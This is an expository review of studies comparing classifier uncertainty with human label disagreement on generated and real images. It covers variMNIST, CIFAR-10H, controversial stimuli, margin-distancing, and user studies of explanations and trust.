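People often see a clear digit or object where a classifier has low confidence, and they sometimes disagree about images that a classifier labels with near certainty. Training the classifier on many people's answers brings its uncertainty closer to theirs. There is much less evidence that low-confidence examples help people understand a classifier, although it is easy to show why they could in simple cases.

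### The digit experiment

Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people online to look at the digits they had generated with guided diffusion. Each person was asked to identify the digit in 500 images, with ten buttons to choose from and no time limit. The researchers excluded 154 people who got fewer than 70% of the check images right. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or about six per image. These images and answers make up the variMNIST dataset.

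Guidance toward a tie between two digits in one classifier produced 9,975 of the dataset's images, and guidance that made two classifiers confidently choose different digits (the disagreement objective) produced 9,968. One caption in the paper attributes the whole dataset to the disagreement objective, which doesn't match these counts.

Each image had two target digits, and the researchers sorted the results into three outcomes:

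| Outcome | Answers that named either target | Answers that named the less popular target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least 80% | At least 10% |
| Bias | At least 80% | Less than 10% |
| Failure | Less than 80% | Any share |

Successes and biases together made up close to 80% of the images. People gave nearly unanimous answers for about half of the images, so at most about half can have been successes. The success rate was above 35% for the digit pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

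Six answers are too few to classify a single image reliably. If 3% of people misread a fairly clear 7 as a 1, about 17% of such images would count as successes. If 20% of people read an image as the second digit, there is still about a one in four chance that none of the six will. The averages over thousands of images are more reliable than the label on any one of them.

### What the two correlations mean

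Human label entropy is the entropy of the shares of people who chose each class. If five people see a 7 and one sees a 1, the entropy is 0.45 nats. Wei and colleagues compared human label entropy with the posterior entropy of five classifiers, before and after training them further on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and variMNIST images labeled with people's answers. For VGG, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between the two entropies rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after this training.

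The first number means that VGG's entropy was almost no help in identifying which of these images people disagreed about. The second shows that six answers are not too noisy to predict. The images contained the information needed to predict human disagreement, and a network of the same design could learn to use it, but VGG had not learned to do so from training on one label per digit.

However, the choice of images probably made the first correlation lower than it would be for ordinary digits. Wei and colleagues generated 1,996 of the images to produce a tie in VGG's output and 3,987 to make VGG confidently disagree with another network. They kept only images with VGG entropy above 0.67 nats in the first group and below 0.55 in the second. But the disagreement images generally divided people more often, so the images on which VGG was confident may well have been the more ambiguous ones to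 people.

Still, a near-tie does not necessarily mean that the input is ambiguous. The researchers had already filtered the images for realism, and many of the remaining ones were clear to people. A network trained on human answers could be a useful second check on each near-tie, but it should not replace the probed classifier.

Human entropy can also be high when an image is unrecognizable rather than ambiguous. Participants had to choose a digit even if they saw none, and random guesses produce very high entropy. The success criterion excludes almost all such cases, because six people guessing at random would meet the 80% requirement less than 0.2% of the time. The share of answers that fall on two classes is therefore more useful than entropy for separating ambiguous images from unrecognizable ones.

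Modest effects in a follow-up experiment suggest that whether an image is ambiguous depends partly on who is looking at it. Eighteen people each labeled about 500 images, and the researchers adapted a network to each person. They then generated images meant to make two particular people see different digits. Compared with the first images, the share on which the two people chose different target digits rose by about 3 percentage points. Among the images that split them this way, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

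The researchers repeated the main experiment with generated photographs in nine classes. Training on the group's answers improved accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 20 for digits.

### Photographs with many human labels

Testing people on ordinary photographs avoids the problem of using images chosen for their effect on a classifier. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers about the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how often people confused a particular deer with a horse, for example. Classifiers trained on these answers were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

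*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared human label entropy with the entropy of eight classifiers trained on single labels, using CIFAR-10H and FER+, a set of faces in which up to ten people judged each expression. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added noise. Neither ensembles nor recalibration made much difference, but training on human answers did.

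| Images | Study | Correlation after ordinary training | Correlation after training on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| variMNIST (VGG) | Wei and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10H | Singh and Pakrashi | 0.24 to 0.35 | – |
| CIFAR-10H | Mendes and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| FER+ | Singh and Pakrashi | 0.42 to 0.55 | – |
| ImageNet-16H | Mendes and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Mendes and colleagues used Pearson correlations and the other two studies used rank correlations, so small differences between rows mean little. The correlations are low but clearly positive, which supports the view that 0.08 is unusually low because of how Wei and colleagues chose their images. The correlations were higher for faces, where the training labels came from a majority vote and people disagreed more.

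Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the finding that, on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight classifiers chose the same class although people did not all agree. This figure overstates the mismatch, because with 51 answers per image, a single stray click counts as disagreement. If each person clicked the wrong label 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would have at least one dissenting answer. The classifiers' shared answer was wrong on only 8 of these 5,044 images. Stray clicks also add noise to the ranking by human entropy, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher than the measured one.

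Someone with a doubtful prediction needs the reverse calculation of how often people disagree when classifiers do. Based on Singh and Pakrashi's counts, people disagreed on 85% of the CIFAR-10H images where the classifiers disagreed and 60% of those where the classifiers agreed. For faces, the figures were 88% and 59%. Disagreement among classifiers is therefore some evidence of real ambiguity, but classifiers also agree on many ambiguous images.

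Generated images can also have labels that people would not give them. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) relabeled part of Ambiguous-MNIST, the artificial digits that Mukhoti and colleagues used to build Dirty-MNIST. A VAE made each digit by mixing the codes of two others, and a classifier supplied the labels. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit.

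The majority label changed for about 33% of these images, compared with about 3% of real MNIST digits. Some changes are expected when an image really is halfway between two digits. But people's agreement was 0.84 for the artificial digits and 0.97 for the real ones (1 is perfect agreement), so many images that a classifier found ambiguous were fairly clear to people. Methods that sort Dirty-MNIST correctly may therefore be detecting what is ambiguous to a classifier more than what is ambiguous to a person.

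### Images on which classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used disagreement to find out which classifiers see images most as people do. For two classifiers, A and B, and two classes, a and b, they searched for an image x that maximizes

min{p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x)}

The score is high only if A detects a and not b, while B detects b and not a. At least one classifier must be wrong about any image that scores well, so the researchers did not need to know the right answer. The search started from random noise and followed the gradient of the score, with no density model to keep the images realistic.

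Thirty people viewed 720 such images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could give all ten a low rating. When both classifiers had learned only to separate the classes, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though the classifiers confidently detected digits in them. When one of the two was a generative classifier, people could almost always recognize a digit, usually the one the generative classifier had detected.

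A generative classifier with a separate VAE for each digit matched people's ratings best. In a second experiment, with 60 people and CIFAR-10 classes, a joint energy-based model matched them best. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. On the ordinary digits alone, the generative classifiers did worse than the discriminative ones. These results partly support using a generative classifier's entropy as a stand-in for human ambiguity, mainly for unusual images.

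The compared models also differed in ways besides their training objective. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by training joint energy-based models with the same architecture but eleven different balances between classifying images and modeling their density. A model with a mixed objective gave the probabilities closest to people's answers on CIFAR-10H. Models with mixed objectives also matched people best in five other comparisons, such as judging how glossy a surface looks.

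A classifier can also be unsure between the same two classes as people are, but on different images. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) tested people and eight classifiers on 300 images between a duck and a rabbit, generated by mixing the two text prompts in different proportions. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of the rabbit prompt than people did, and most switched more abruptly. An image to which a classifier assigns equal probabilities for the two animals would therefore tend to look more like a duck to people.

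One would expect this pattern from a misplaced boundary, but the comparison leaves out part of the classifiers' output. The researchers added up the probabilities of the duck classes and, separately, the rabbit classes, then rescaled the two totals to sum to one. A classifier that gave 98% of its probability to other objects could still appear to be choosing between a duck and a rabbit. The difference was also smaller when they repeated the test with elephants and rabbits.

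### How much can an example near the boundary reveal?

Suppose a lender accepts every applicant whose score is at least w, a threshold between 0 and 1. The lender publishes four decisions: rejections at 0.1 and 0.3, and acceptances at 0.7 and 0.9. The threshold must be above 0.3 and at most 0.7. The nearest decision on each side of the threshold sets this range, so the decisions at 0.1 and 0.9 add nothing, and neither would a thousand more acceptances above 0.7.

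If the nearest examples were at 0.48 and 0.52 instead, the range of possible thresholds would shrink from 0.4 to 0.04. If the lender also returned probabilities, a single exact tie would reveal the threshold.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, use this example to show why an organization might want to hide its boundary cases. Let x₋ be the highest rejected score and x₊ the lowest accepted one, and suppose that an applicant considers every threshold between them equally likely. Raising a reported score from x to x′ then raises the applicant's estimated chance of acceptance by

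(min(x′, x₊) − x) / (x₊ − x₋)

for a true score x between x₋ and x₊. An applicant with a score of 0.45 who reports 0.55 gains 25 percentage points if the nearest published examples are at 0.3 and 0.7. With examples at 0.44 and 0.56, the gain is 83 points. The information that makes the lender's rule easier to understand also makes it easier to cheat.

Their remedy, margin-distancing, is to publish only examples whose margin is above a cutoff, α. Here the margin is an input's distance from the boundary, not the gap between two probabilities. For flat boundaries through the center of a sphere of possible inputs, Yan and Zhang prove that the published examples determine the boundary's direction to within an angle of arcsin α. That angle is 30 degrees when α = 0.5 and less than 6 degrees when α = 0.1.

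They also prove that raising the cutoff in this setting never makes an applicant more certain about a change that crosses the boundary. In other settings it can, because removing examples lets in more candidate models. If most of the new candidates agree with the real model about a pair of inputs, certainty about that pair goes up. In tests on real data, certainty mostly fell as the cutoff rose.

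These results assume that the viewer knows what kind of rule the classifier uses, which is rarely true for images. The number of examples needed also grows with the number of input variables. Five well-chosen ties determine a flat boundary over five latent variables, but a flat boundary over 784 pixels requires 784, and a neural network's boundary is not flat. Thirty near-ties can be enough only if the viewer already has good guesses about which features matter.

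### Do people predict the classifier better?

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes two boundaries that a person might learn. The task's boundary determines the right answer, and the model's boundary determines the prediction. Asking people to predict the model's output tests whether they know the model's boundary. Someone who is good at recognizing digits can be bad at predicting which ones a classifier will get wrong.

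An experiment therefore needs a classifier that makes enough mistakes to distinguish participants who can predict its labels from those who only know the correct ones. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted whether a classifier would label each picture as being about baseball, and some of them also saw the picture's four nearest neighbors. The classifier labeled 14 of every 20 pictures correctly, so a participant who recognized baseball perfectly and assumed that the classifier did too would score 70%. Only a higher score would be evidence that the participant had learned something about the classifier.

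When Bhatt and colleagues asked people to draw a classifier's boundary, a varied set of points worked best, both with five points and with ten. But the researchers chose that set for influence and variety, so the test supports showing varied examples but provides little evidence about near-ties.

Counterfactuals are closer to near-ties because each one lies just across the boundary from a given input. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single changed case, with ones that give a range of values. Compared with no explanation, the ranges significantly increased how much people relied on the AI, while the single cases produced an increase that was not significant. The advantage of the ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants.

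The threshold example suggests that a range might help more partly because it conveys more about where the decision changes. It also makes sense that the benefit would depend on seeing the features involved. But relying on a system more is only an improvement if the system is right. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that the effects of explanations on people vary and can even run counter to actual performance.

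### Do uncertainty scores and explanations help people rely on it appropriately?

A high uncertainty score should make people more cautious about a wrong prediction, but some wrong predictions get low scores, which can mislead people. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) asked five medical experts to judge nine predictions about blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and three of those six had low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

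The study concludes that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent people from relying too much on a model. That is plausible, but half of the wrong predictions came with a score that encouraged agreement, and the study had no comparison group without scores. When the experts became more confident after seeing an explanation of the uncertainty, they said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. This may show that the explanations were sensible, or only that people like explanations that agree with them.

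*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI system. They saw an explanation of the system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a number for the uncertainty. All could open the documents the system had used. Participants found the explanations helpful but overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, regardless of whether the system was right or certain. Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more, while the others tended to use the documents.

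These ratings measure what people found useful, which may differ from what improved their decisions. They do suggest showing the inputs alongside any description of why a classifier is unsure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) has a better measure for this purpose. In its design, members of the public judge 15 classifications of skin lesions and receive a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions. The study compares their trust with the classifier's performance on those cases.

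None of these studies tested whether near-ties teach people to predict a classifier's output better than other examples do. A direct test would show one group near-ties, another typical members of each class, and a third a mixture, then ask everyone to predict the classifier's output on new inputs. It would have to score inputs near the boundary separately, because near-ties are so rare among ordinary test digits that learning exactly where the boundary lies would barely improve someone's score on a random sample.
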